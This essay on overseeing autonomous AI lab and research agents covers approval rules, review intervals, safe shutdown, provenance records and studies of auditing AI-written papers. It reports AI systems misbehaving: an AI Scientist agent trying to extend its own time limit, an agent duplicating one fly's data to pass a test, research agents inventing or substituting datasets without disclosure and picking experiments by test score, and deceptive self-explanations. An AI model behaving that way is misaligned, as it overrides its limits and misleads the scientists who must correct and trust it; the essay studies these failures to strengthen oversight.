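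The Chalmers researchers could check the work when they selected hypotheses and carried plates between workstations. Someone carrying a plate might notice a spill or a dry well. AutoDNA doesn't need anyone to carry plates, so its users depend more on what the software checks and displays. In one test, AutoDNA's code omitted a reagent transfer, and the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells. The code-writing agent found the omission using descriptions of how the instruments operate. If it hadn't, a user who could see only the schedule would have seen nothing wrong.

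### Approving every plan or approving limits once

Tobias and Wahab want people who understand an experiment to review and approve all the plans and executable code before it runs, and they want the system to prevent any changes to either after approval. The review would cover the hazards of the materials, the identity of any biological sequences and strains, the handling and disposal of everything used, and the arrangements for spills and safe shutdown. They ask developers to provide visual symbols and short plain-language summaries, because robot code is otherwise slow to review.

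They give several reasons. They don't consider AI trustworthy enough to take charge of safety. No legal system holds a machine liable for damage, so they want a person to be responsible for every run, partly because the prospect of liability encourages care. They also worry that a single high-profile accident could hold back the whole field. Prior approval matters even more in a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments for distant customers. If faulty code loads the wrong material there, the people who know the experiment are less likely to notice in time.

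A strict version of this rule would exclude some useful behaviour. In another AutoDNA test, three users submitted jobs at once, and one job needed a heater that another was using. The agents rewrote the code to use a thermal cycler, which can hold a sample at the same temperature. Sharing the equipment saved 168.8 minutes compared with running the jobs one after another. Under Tobias and Wahab's rule, a person would have had to approve the new code, whatever the hour. King told Tobias and Wahab that he began building robot scientists partly because he saw laboratories empty every evening. A system that has to wait overnight for a reviewer loses some of the benefit of using the laboratory during those hours.

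The alternative is to approve limits once and let the system proceed within them, as Liu and colleagues did in Toronto. OpenAI and Ginkgo took a similar approach when they used GPT-5 to reduce the cost of making proteins without living cells. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that people set the objective and the experimental guardrails at the start, while GPT-5 designed the experiments. Software checked that each design was sound and that the robots could carry it out, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, and people prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Che, Thavarajah and colleagues) reports a cost per gram 40% lower than the previous best.

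Speed is a fairly weak argument for approving limits once in this case. The project tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six months. Spending ten minutes reviewing each plate would have taken about 97 hours in total, or less than four hours a week. The designs also came in six rounds, so the laboratory would have waited for approval only six times. The argument is much stronger for a platform like PoLARIS, which starts a new experiment every six minutes.

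A better argument is that the reviewer may have nothing useful to add. The Decoder notes that people can hardly predict by intuition how a small change to one of these protein-making mixtures will affect the result. A reviewer could confirm that a mixture was safe and feasible, but not that it was worth trying. If the ingredients are harmless and software has already checked feasibility, having a reviewer sign off on each plate would be close to the veneer of oversight that Manheim and Homewood describe.

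But the OpenAI and Ginkgo team changed the setup after setting the limits. In the third step, it gave GPT-5 access to the internet, a computer and data analysis tools, and switched to a better DNA template and cell extract. Performance jumped, and the paper credits all these changes together. Approval for a model without internet access shouldn't automatically cover the same model with it, so a laboratory that approves limits once also needs to decide which changes cancel the approval.

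In *Risks of AI scientists*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should put safeguards before autonomy. They point out that an agent can follow every step of a procedure correctly and still produce a toxic gas, and that a series of individually harmless actions can be dangerous in some contexts. They recommend that, until better safety methods exist, experts supervise agents more closely and limit autonomous work to well-understood, lower-risk tasks.

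Tang and colleagues propose requiring human approval for only some actions. An agent would start with restricted tasks and gain freedom as it met safety targets. For routine urgent decisions, it would use actions that people had validated beforehand, while decisions with longer-term consequences would get a slower, fuller assessment. An expert would have to confirm any action with too little supporting data. They also mention the option of having a committee of experts approve each request that involves a potentially dangerous tool. They concede that more thorough checks slow the system down and may rule out some real-time uses.

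Software can reduce the reviewer's work without replacing the reviewer. Before a person reviews a draft procedure, AutoLabs has a language model check it against a list covering units, timings and transfers between plates. R&D World reports that checks with the list improved the order and form of the steps. Checks without the list were better at finding wrong chemical amounts, but they sometimes introduced unnecessary steps, such as adding extra water. A person reviewing AutoLabs' procedures should therefore still check the amounts closely.

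The two sides disagree less about optimisers than about agents. An optimiser's settings vary during a campaign but its code stays the same, so a person can approve the code and the whole range of settings beforehand. This approval addresses most of Tobias and Wahab's concerns without interrupting the run. But an agent that writes new instrument code or introduces new reagents may do something that nobody considered when approving the limits.

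The sensible compromise is to let an agent vary conditions within a range people have reviewed, and to require a new approval before it uses a new material, runs new code on equipment or does something irreversible. AutoDNA's agents would then have needed permission to add the surfactant, but not to repeat the procedure with it. The laboratory could approve equivalent instruments in advance, which would allow the switch from the heater to the thermal cycler. Software separate from the agent should determine when a request needs approval, since an agent that misjudges a risk may also misjudge whether to ask about it. No trial in these sources compares accidents or scientific errors under the different approval rules, so this recommendation is based on reasoning.

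### How often to look

Between approval points, a supervisor has to decide how often to check the run. Checking more often takes more time but catches errors sooner. A simple calculation balances these two effects.

Suppose each review costs c, errors arise at a rate of r per hour, and each hour of undetected error costs L. If the supervisor reviews the run every T hours, the reviews cost c/T per hour. An error is equally likely to begin at any point between two reviews, so on average it continues for T/2 hours before the next one. The expected loss from errors is therefore rLT/2 per hour, and the total cost per hour is:

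C = c/T + rLT/2

The first term falls as T increases and the second rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

T = √(2c/(rL))

For example, suppose a review takes half an hour of a scientist's time (c = 0.5), an error arises once in 100 hours on average (r = 0.01), and each hour of undetected error wastes one hour of the scientist's work (L = 1). The review interval that loses the least time overall to reviews and errors is then √(1/0.01), or 10 hours.

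| Hours between reviews | Cost of reviews per hour | Expected loss per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.260 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 40 | 0.013 | 0.200 | 0.213 |

The supervisor doesn't need precise estimates, because reviewing twice or half as often as the ideal raises the total by only a quarter. Large differences in the stakes do change the ideal interval, though. If an hour of error wasted 100 hours' worth of work, perhaps because the samples were irreplaceable, the ideal interval would be one hour.

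The formula assumes that every review catches any error present, which is optimistic. If each review has an independent chance p of catching an error, the cheapest interval becomes:

T = √(c/(rL(1/p − 1/2)))

If each review has a 50% chance of catching a fault, the supervisor in the example should review the run about every 5.8 hours, and the total cost rises from 0.10 to 0.17. But misses are often not independent. Someone who checks the fly plots every hour will miss the one-frame shift every time, so the laboratory needs a better cue rather than more reviews.

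The calculation also assumes that losses build up steadily. That is reasonable for an agent analysing the wrong signal, but not for a command that could crack a vessel in its first minute. Periodic review can't prevent sudden damage, so the laboratory has to rely on approval beforehand or an automatic limit.

### Stopping a run

A supervisor who finds a problem may need to pause the run, shut it down or undo some of its effects, and each of these requires a different control.

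A pause stops the system from starting new actions. It is the mildest response and suits a run that looks odd but not dangerous. Designers have to decide exactly what it stops, because pausing only the agent leaves the instrument working through any measurements in its queue. Chemical reactions also continue during a pause. A sample that should spend ten minutes in acid may spend an hour there while people discuss what to do, and the later results may be useless even if the robot resumes at the correct step.

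A safe shutdown brings the equipment to a condition that will stay safe without further attention, which often isn't the same as switching everything off. For example, a pump may be slowly adding a reagent to a reaction that gives off heat, with a stirrer and a cooling system running. The safe order is usually to stop the pump first and keep stirring and cooling until the reagent already in the vessel has reacted. A button that cuts all the power also stops the cooling while the reaction continues.

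The possible rise in temperature after a stop is easy to estimate from the amount of unreacted reagent. Suppose the complete reaction would heat the mixture by 150°C if no heat escaped, and a fifth of the total reagent is in the vessel but hasn't reacted. Without cooling, that fifth can heat the mixture by up to 30°C. A vessel at 60°C could therefore reach 90°C, which is too hot if its limit is 80°C. Stopping only the stirrer can also be dangerous, because unreacted material may collect in one place and react all at once when stirring resumes.

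Designers therefore must work out the shutdown sequence for each stage of a procedure before the run starts. Tobias and Wahab include safe shutdown among the things people should review beforehand. Shutdown sequences would also be good candidates for the validated actions that Tang and colleagues propose for urgent decisions, since a supervisor has no time to work out the chemistry in an emergency. For some stages, the safest sequence may be to let the current step finish.

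Tobias and Wahab also want a human supervisor to be available and have the authority to pause or end any autonomous experiment, for example with a "kill switch". Their concern is security. The supervisor would act on signs of malicious behaviour, such as an AI system's attempts to hide or falsify details of an experiment, and would report the incident to the authorities. Supervisors need the same authority to deal with ordinary scientific faults, which may be harder to act on because someone who suspects a problem in hour 150 of a 163-hour run has to risk a week's work on that suspicion. A laboratory can make the decision easier by identifying beforehand the steps at which a pause won't harm the sample.

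There is little evidence on whether such controls work. Tobias and Wahab recommend the kill switch and safe shutdown but present no tested designs, and Liu and colleagues' campaign in Toronto did not test its emergency stop. A laboratory can run its own tests with water in place of the reagents. It should trigger the stop at every stage, including while a robot arm is holding an open container, and measure how long the equipment takes to reach a safe condition. It should also check whether queued jobs start afterwards and whether the stop works when the agent's software has frozen. Because The AI Scientist tried to extend its own time limit, the stop should also run on a computer that the agent can't change.

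Rollback restores an earlier state. It works well for files, code and database entries if the laboratory has kept earlier versions, but it can't restore a spent sample or separate a mixture. Even digital rollback can be incomplete, because the system may already have used the faulty result. AutoDNA archives successful procedures so that its agents can reuse them. The Chalmers system checks new hypotheses against stored results, and it gave one hypothesis about proline a lower priority because earlier measurements contradicted it. This saves experiments when the stored results are right. If a stored result is wrong, deleting it doesn't bring back the experiments that the system skipped because of it. Somebody has to find and reconsider the decisions to skip them, which is possible only if the laboratory recorded which results each decision used.

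## Records that let a user reconstruct the work

Some errors leave a result that looks right, and a scientist can find them only by reconstructing how the system produced it. The agent that used one fly to represent a whole group made such an error. Passi and Singh explain that the biologists had data from an experiment in which a small LED turned on and off near some fruit flies. Software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every video frame, and the agent had to compare the speeds with the light on and off.

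The laboratory's rule is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. The agent instead picked one fly with plenty of labelled data and duplicated its values to stand in for the rest. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group average, so the agent's answer fell within the test's tolerance and passed. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps.

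The shortcut matters even though the number was about right. Suppose five flies speed up by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 6, which is also the third fly's value. But a biologist needs the spread of the five values to judge whether other flies would react the same way, and five copies of the third fly's value have no spread. An output file with one row per fly would have exposed the problem at once, so saving intermediate results is one of the easiest ways to make work checkable.

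### What to record

The main part of the record is the trace, which lists a system's steps, tool calls, inputs and results in order. A checker also needs information that the trace may leave out.

| Record | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Data, with versions and exclusions | Confirm which samples the result depends on |
| Versions and settings of models and tools | Tell a change in the science from a change in the software |
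| Prompts and responses | Compare the instructions with what the agent did |
| Code | Find steps that the written description omits |
| Tool calls and their results | Confirm that a measurement or analysis took place |
| Discarded runs | Count the attempts behind a reported success |
| Human overrides | Separate people's decisions from the system's |

Readers need records of discarded runs to judge a result, though laboratories are probably most tempted to skip these because they look like waste. If an agent tries 20 independent analyses of pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect". A reader who sees only that analysis can't know about the other 19. Ventura similarly considers studies of antimicrobial peptides strongest if they report every candidate tested. He also describes a search for anticancer peptides in which a model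 reduced about 36 million candidates to just over 100 for testing. Fifteen of these reduced the viability of breast cancer cells, and three became leads. A report that named only the three leads would hide how much laboratory work was still needed after the model narrowed the candidates.

A record of a human override should include the system's original proposal, the change, the person who made it and the reason. When the Toronto researcher raised the injection limit, for example, an auditor would need to know that the researcher, not the agent, made the change.

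Predictors and optimisers need decision records too, although they have no prompts or conversations to save. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) recommends recording the model's version, the exact input after any preprocessing, the settings, the confidence estimate, the decision rule and the resulting action. Suppose a classifier scores a sample at 0.82, and the laboratory's software sends every sample above 0.80 for further imaging. If the laboratory keeps only the images, nobody can tell later that a slightly higher cut-off would have excluded that sample.

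Even a complete record may not let anyone repeat the work, because the provider may have retired the model. A checker can still examine what happened if the original responses were saved.

### Tracing one claim to its data

Provenance is the history of how a result came about. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard describes it using three kinds of record. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is anyone or anything responsible for the activity, such as a person or ordinary software. Links between the records show which activity generated an entity and which entities that activity used.

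A provenance record for the fly analysis might look like this, using the invented numbers from above:

| Record | Kind | Links |
|---|---|---|
| "Flies moved 6 mm per second faster with the light on" | Entity | Generated by the averaging step |
| Averaging step | Activity | Used the averaging script and the rows for fly 3 in the speed table; carried out by the coding agent |
| Speed table | Entity | Generated by the tracking step |
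| Tracking step | Activity | Used the video; carried out by the tracking software |

An auditor who starts from the claim needs to follow only one link to find that the averaging step used a single fly. But this works only if the record is detailed enough. If it showed only that the step used the speed table, every link would be correct, but the auditor would miss the shortcut.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to cover prompts, model calls, responses and the tools an AI agent runs. Its example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors collect data on each layer, a physics model simulates the options for the next one, and a scoring routine rates them. A language model then chooses an option. Each choice informs the next, so one mistake can affect many later layers.

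A user can trace a bad layer back to the prompt and sensor data behind it, and trace a bad decision forward to everything that depended on it, which a laboratory needs to do to undo the effects of a wrong result. Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still in development, and they demonstrated that the system can answer questions about these links but did not measure whether it helps people find more errors.

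### Four hidden failures in AI-generated research

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much logs and code help an auditor. They first looked for methodological failures in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. The AI Scientist v2 is a successor to the agent that tried to extend its own time limit.

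The researchers invented a task so that neither AI system could have been trained on it. In this task, a program must accept or reject a string of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". The systems had to develop a method for learning such rules, test it and report the results.

In the first test, each system had to choose four benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods) from a list of 20 that varied in difficulty. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy ones, but in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across the difficulty levels until the researchers gave it the best existing score on each dataset. Easy datasets then rose from 18.0% to 47.1% of its choices.

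The second test checked whether test data had leaked into training. The researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test answers. Neither system did this, but in two of 20 runs Agent Laboratory used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and its papers didn't disclose the change. The AI Scientist v2 did something similar in five of 20 runs, sometimes without disclosure, and reported 100% accuracy in three of them.

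For the third test, the researchers supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the errors so that accuracy would look better on one of them. Neither system consistently chose the more favourable measure, but their choices were still arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-weighted measure in all 20 runs in which the prompt listed it first. When the prompt listed the colour-weighted measure first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported other measures instead of these two in 16 of 40 runs.

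The fourth failure, post-hoc selection, is running several experiments and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test data. Good practice is to choose a method using training and validation data, then use the test data once. The researchers gave each system five completed experiments to choose from, then reversed the order of the test scores and left the other scores alone. A system that followed good practice would make the same choices as before.

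| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems changed their choices, and The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst experiment almost half the time. This is the most serious of the four results because the selection would inflate the reported performance, and the finished paper might not show it. Both systems ran on 2025 models, so the rates may not apply to current agents. The researchers had to replace one of The AI Scientist v2's original models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because its provider had retired it.

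### What the logs and code revealed

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these failures. For each type of failure, it examined 200 research projects, half of which contained the failure. In one condition it received only the finished paper, and in the other it also received the logs and code.

| Failure | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged with logs and code |
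|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as a coin toss. The logs and code raised its F1 score from 0.48 to 0.75. F1 combines recall, the share of faulty projects that the auditor flags, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct:

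F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Among 100 faulty and 100 sound projects, the auditor with full records would flag about 78 faulty ones and 30 sound ones. Its recall is 78%, its precision is 72% (78/108), and its F1 score is 0.75. The F1 score makes the auditor look better than it is, because flagging every project would score 0.67. Accuracy is more informative here, since flagging every project would be right only half the time.

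False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice if faults were rarer than in the test. If one project in ten were faulty, the auditor would correctly flag about 78 of every 1,000 projects and wrongly flag 270. A scientist would have to check every flag, and more than three-quarters of them would be false.

The study included no human auditors, so it doesn't show how much a scientist would gain from the same records. A scientist might recognise subtler faults, or might stop reading the logs partway through. The researchers inserted some of the faults by hand, by editing the code and logs. These may be easier to find than natural faults, and one of them, data leakage, showed the largest improvement. The auditor received the logs and code together, so the results don't show which helped more. Still, accuracy rose by at least 15 percentage points for every failure, which is good evidence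 that finished papers leave out information an auditor needs.

### Why complete logs are not enough

A log can contain every step and still be too long to use. Passi and Singh give the example of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

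Kosmos is an agent that analyses datasets and searches the literature for up to 12 hours at a time. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. A reviewer who spent one second on each line would need nearly 12 hours for the code alone, about as long as the run itself.

Records can be hard to interpret as well as long. Passi and Singh note that they are often scattered across plans, tool calls and the agent's memory, and that users often can't tell from them why an agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint. If the laboratory saves the live cues that a supervisor uses during a run, these can also help users reconstruct the work. A plot of a fly's leg speed, for example, takes seconds to check.

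*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), the source of the presidents example, describes AGDebugger, a tool that makes long logs easier to explore. It gives an overview of the conversation between agents and lets the user return to an earlier message, edit it and run the system again from there. A user who suspects that one message caused an error can change it and see whether the answer changes. They may need to repeat the comparison several times, since agents' behavior varies from run to run.

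*LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes another approach, which lets people question the provenance records in plain language. This could save a lot of reading, but the language model that answers can misread the question or the records. It should show the records it used so that the user can check the answers that matter.

Asking the agent what it did and why is the quickest option, but Passi and Singh warn against relying on the reply. Citing other researchers' work, they report that models' accounts of their own reasoning are often incomplete, inaccurate or deceptive, sometimes in ways that are hard to detect, though they don't give error rates. The explanation is also generated text, and it may not match the process that produced the action. An agent that used only one fly could still write that it "averaged the speeds across flies", since that is how people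 usually describe the task.

In a more direct example from Luo and colleagues, Agent Laboratory made up its own dataset. The logs included the system's reason, which was to speed up training or prototyping, but the paper it wrote didn't mention the substitution, which readers needed to know about to interpret the result.

An agent's explanation can still help a checker decide where to look. If the agent says it averaged across flies, the checker can compare that claim with the code and the rows it used. This requires a record that doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or memory, so separate software should log the tool calls and results, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit the log.

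### Linking every claim to a source

Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. Kosmos offers something close to this, since every statement in its reports cites either a published paper or the notebook (a file of code and results) that produced it. A reader can start with the claims that matter and ignore most of the 42,000 lines of code.

Mitchener and colleagues, many of whom work for Kosmos's developer, Edison Scientific, asked outside scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists judged 79.4% accurate, which leaves 21 wrong, an average of seven per report. Accuracy varied by type of statement. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

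| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% (11 of 19) |

With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 35% and 80%. But the low result makes sense, because a synthesis statement interprets an analysis in light of the literature, and that inference can be wrong even when the analysis and the literature are both sound. A reader with limited time should probably check these statements first.

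The study measured whether the statements were true, but didn't test whether the links help readers find the false ones. The evaluators couldn't see the cited code or papers, so they had to do their own analysis or literature search. The figures describe the 2025 version. Edison Scientific (2026) refers to a "Legacy Kosmos" that relied on specialised agents with hand-crafted tools, and says it has stopped building such tools because language models can write the code instead. The change may have affected accuracy, and it probably gives a checker more new code to read.

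A claim can be linked to real data and still be wrong. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, reconstructed Kosmos's analyses for three hypotheses about radiation and compared the results with those from randomly chosen genes.

One hypothesis was that the activity of a cell's DNA repair genes predicts how strongly its p53 genes, which react to DNA damage, respond to radiation. The data covered only four cell lines, and the correlation was weak and negative. About 76% of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong, so Nusrat and Nusrat judged the hypothesis false. Another hypothesis was that two genes might predict the response of breast cancer cells. One, CDO1, did better than 99.6% of random genes, while the other was unremarkable. The third was that a 12-gene signature could predict the return of prostate cancer. The signature ranked patients better than 98% of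 random signatures did, but its effect size was ordinary, so Nusrat and Nusrat called the hypothesis uncertain.

Someone who followed the link for the first hypothesis could have found a real dataset and a working analysis. To reject the claim, they would also have needed to notice that four cell lines is a very small sample and to ask what random genes would show. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate how often Kosmos is wrong, and the tests reused the data Kosmos had analysed. The tests still show that good records let outsiders rebuild the analyses and test them in a way that Kosmos had not.

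Google researchers have tried to check the links automatically. Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, require that every claim have a recorded chain of evidence and that the chain support the claim. Their system attaches a source to each claim before it produces the paper, and a separate component compares the claim with its source. If a claim goes further than its evidence, the system rewrites it more cautiously.

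Google researchers audited 75 papers from their own system and four others. They reran the code to check reported scores, looked up every reference, checked whether the code solved the intended task, and used language models to compare the described method with the code. In the worst of the other systems, 21% of references pointed to papers that don't exist. Some papers described sophisticated algorithms when the code contained a simple rule. The Google system's papers had no invented references, and all their scores matched the reruns.

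Google designed both the system and the audit, so an outside test would be more convincing. Looking up a reference proves that a paper exists, and rerunning code can confirm a score, but neither shows that the experiment was a sensible way to answer the question. The agent in the fly experiment could have passed both checks, because rerunning its code would have produced the same average.

### Looking for patterns across many papers

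Links help a reader check one report, but an autonomous system can write reports faster than people can read them. The Fully Automated Research System, or FARS, produced more than 166 papers in about 417 hours in early 2026, or about one every two and a half hours. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) built charts to help scientists decide which of the first 103 papers to examine.

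The charts show how review scores vary, which weaknesses occur together, how topics and weaknesses change over time, and which fields get the best scores. Low-scoring papers, for instance, more often had weak comparisons with existing methods and too little statistical testing. A scientist who saw the same weakness in dozens of papers could correct the system's instructions once instead of criticising each paper separately. Finding such a pattern by checking one claim at a time would take much longer.

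The weak point is the data behind the charts. The review scores and comments come from an AI reviewing service. A language model extracted the weaknesses from those comments, and people then verified and standardised them. AIMC uses the review score as a paper's "impact" and measures novelty by how rare the paper's keywords are in the collection, so an odd choice of terms could make an ordinary paper look original. Luo and colleagues also found that their auditor could barely detect methodological failures from papers alone. If the AI reviewer has the same difficulty, a chart of its criticisms will leave out many of the failures that matter most.

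Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and the reviews may compound. They present AIMC as a way to direct experts' attention rather than replace their judgement. No domain experts have formally evaluated it, so nobody yet knows whether scientists who use it choose better papers to inspect or find more mistakes. A simple trial would give some experts the papers that AIMC recommends and others a random selection, and count the serious errors each group finds.

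A laboratory with many AI-generated reports could use both AIMC's charts and Kosmos's links. The charts would help researchers choose which reports to open, and the links would lead them from a doubtful claim to its code and data. The laboratory should also check a few reports at random, since a method that depends on AI reviews will tend to miss faults that the reviewer can't detect. AIMC doesn't yet connect its charts to the underlying work, but Pal and Mueller suggest that future versions could include execution traces and experiment logs.

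## How well scientists catch the system's errors

Live plots, approval points and records help only if the person using them notices the errors. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed systems that carry out research and examined what an outsider could check. Of 24 runnable systems, 83% came with their code, but only 38% included the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run. Almost all the systems they discuss require a person to approve the work at some point. Ding and colleagues treat that person as another stage of verification whose reliability must be established. A log that records only "accepted" or "rejected" can't establish it, because a careful approval and a careless one produce the same entry.

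### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 (5%) are wrong. A reviewer catches 70% of the errors but also rejects 10% of the sound outputs. The reviewer accepts 855 sound outputs and 15 wrong ones, so about 1.7% of the accepted outputs are wrong. The laboratory also loses 95 sound outputs, nearly three-quarters of the 130 that the reviewer rejects.

If e is the system's error rate, d the share of errors the reviewer catches and f the share of sound outputs the reviewer rejects, the error rate among accepted results is:

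e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Now suppose the developers improve the system until only 2% of its outputs are wrong. The result depends on whether the reviewer keeps paying attention. In the table, f stays at 10%.

| System's error rate | Errors caught | Wrong results accepted | All results accepted | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 15 | 870 | 1.7% |
| 2% | 70% | 6 | 888 | 0.7% |
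| 2% | 40% | 12 | 894 | 1.3% |
| 2% | 25% | 15 | 897 | 1.7% |
| 2% | 10% | 18 | 900 | 2.0% |

If the reviewer's catch rate falls to 25%, the better system delivers as many wrong results as the old one. In the last row, the reviewer rejects wrong and sound outputs equally often, so the review does not lower the error rate. An inattentive reviewer would probably also reject fewer sound outputs, but this changes little. With f at 2%, the fourth row's final rate is still about 1.5%.

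The final error rate also doesn't show how little the reviewer now contributes. If each review takes six minutes, 1,000 reviews take 100 hours. The attentive reviewer of the old system finds an error about every three hours, while the inattentive reviewer of the new system finds one every 20 hours. A laboratory in that position might do better to review fewer outputs more carefully.

### Automation bias

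Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. For example, a chemist makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong peak assignment despite contradictory data, and an error of omission by ignoring a dry well because no alarm sounded.

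Much of the controlled evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the product credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
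|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The drop reflects both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice, so it overstates the harm compared with working unaided. Other studies suggest that bad advice still does some harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated test of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy below baseline. In another trial, cited in *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw systematically biased predictions.

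Training again seemed protective in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging study that used written cases. The odds ratio for training level was 0.09, a very large effect, but its size is uncertain because there were only 20 residents.

People don't always defer to AI systems. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child welfare service whose software sometimes showed call workers a miscalculated risk score. The workers' decisions matched the correct score, which they hadn't seen, better than the displayed one, apparently because they used other information about the case. But Ding and colleagues cite work in which participants who overestimated their own skill relied too little on AI advice, which in a laboratory would mean discarding sound results.

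The medical findings probably hold for science in direction, but the percentages don't. A radiologist makes a quick decision about one image, whereas a scientist can often repeat a measurement or ask a colleague. But the radiologist is judging a familiar kind of case with an established answer, while a biologist reviewing an agent's statistics may be outside their own expertise, and there may be no known right answer. The call workers' advantage came from independent information, so a scientist who sees only the agent's report will probably catch fewer errors than one who also knows the samples.

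### Rare failures and lost skills

People who review an accurate system's outputs get little practice at finding errors. Someone who checks 20 outputs a day will encounter an error about once a week if 1% are wrong, but about once every ten working weeks if 0.1% are. By then, they may have stopped looking for errors or forgotten what one looks like.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that industrial automation takes over routine work and leaves people to monitor for rare, serious failures, while they lose the skills needed to deal with them. Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) apply her argument to laboratories in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, an opinion article in *Digital Discovery*. They also cite the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's point that as AI systems become more capable and adaptive, people find it harder to understand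 the systems' behaviour and limits, even though they still have to step in when something goes wrong.

Leonel da Silva and colleagues worry most about young scientists. An experienced chemist who moves to a self-driving laboratory still knows how a pipette feels when something is wrong, but a student who trains there may never learn this, or develop a sense of when to doubt an automated result. The argument is plausible, but they don't measure any loss of skill. A laboratory could measure it by having trainees do a few experiments by hand each term and comparing their results over the years.

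To keep scientists engaged with an opaque system, they recommend tools that turn its output into something an expert can judge. For example, a generative model may propose a molecule without a way to make it. Programs such as AIZynthFinder and ASKCOS suggest synthetic routes, which a chemist can assess step by step without understanding how the model chose the molecule. They also want laboratories to register the model, the training data parameters and the validation protocol before a high-stakes discovery project begins, as clinical researchers do with trials.

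Their main example is weaker than their argument. They blame poor oversight at A-Lab and say that many of its discoveries came from reinterpretation or analytical errors, but the developers' correction upheld most of the syntheses. They contrast A-Lab with a success in which people stayed closely involved, but their reference for that success gives the original A-Lab paper's title and lead authors.

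An experiment can confirm some results however the system reached them, as with the dye in Toronto, so opacity may be less of a problem than they fear. But somebody has to know how to do the experiment and read the data, so relying on experiments makes the loss of skill matter more.

### Measuring detection with planted errors

Researchers can measure a reviewer's detection rate directly by inserting known errors. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel* with an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos without help. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The instructions warned that the assistant could be wrong but didn't mention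 these changes.

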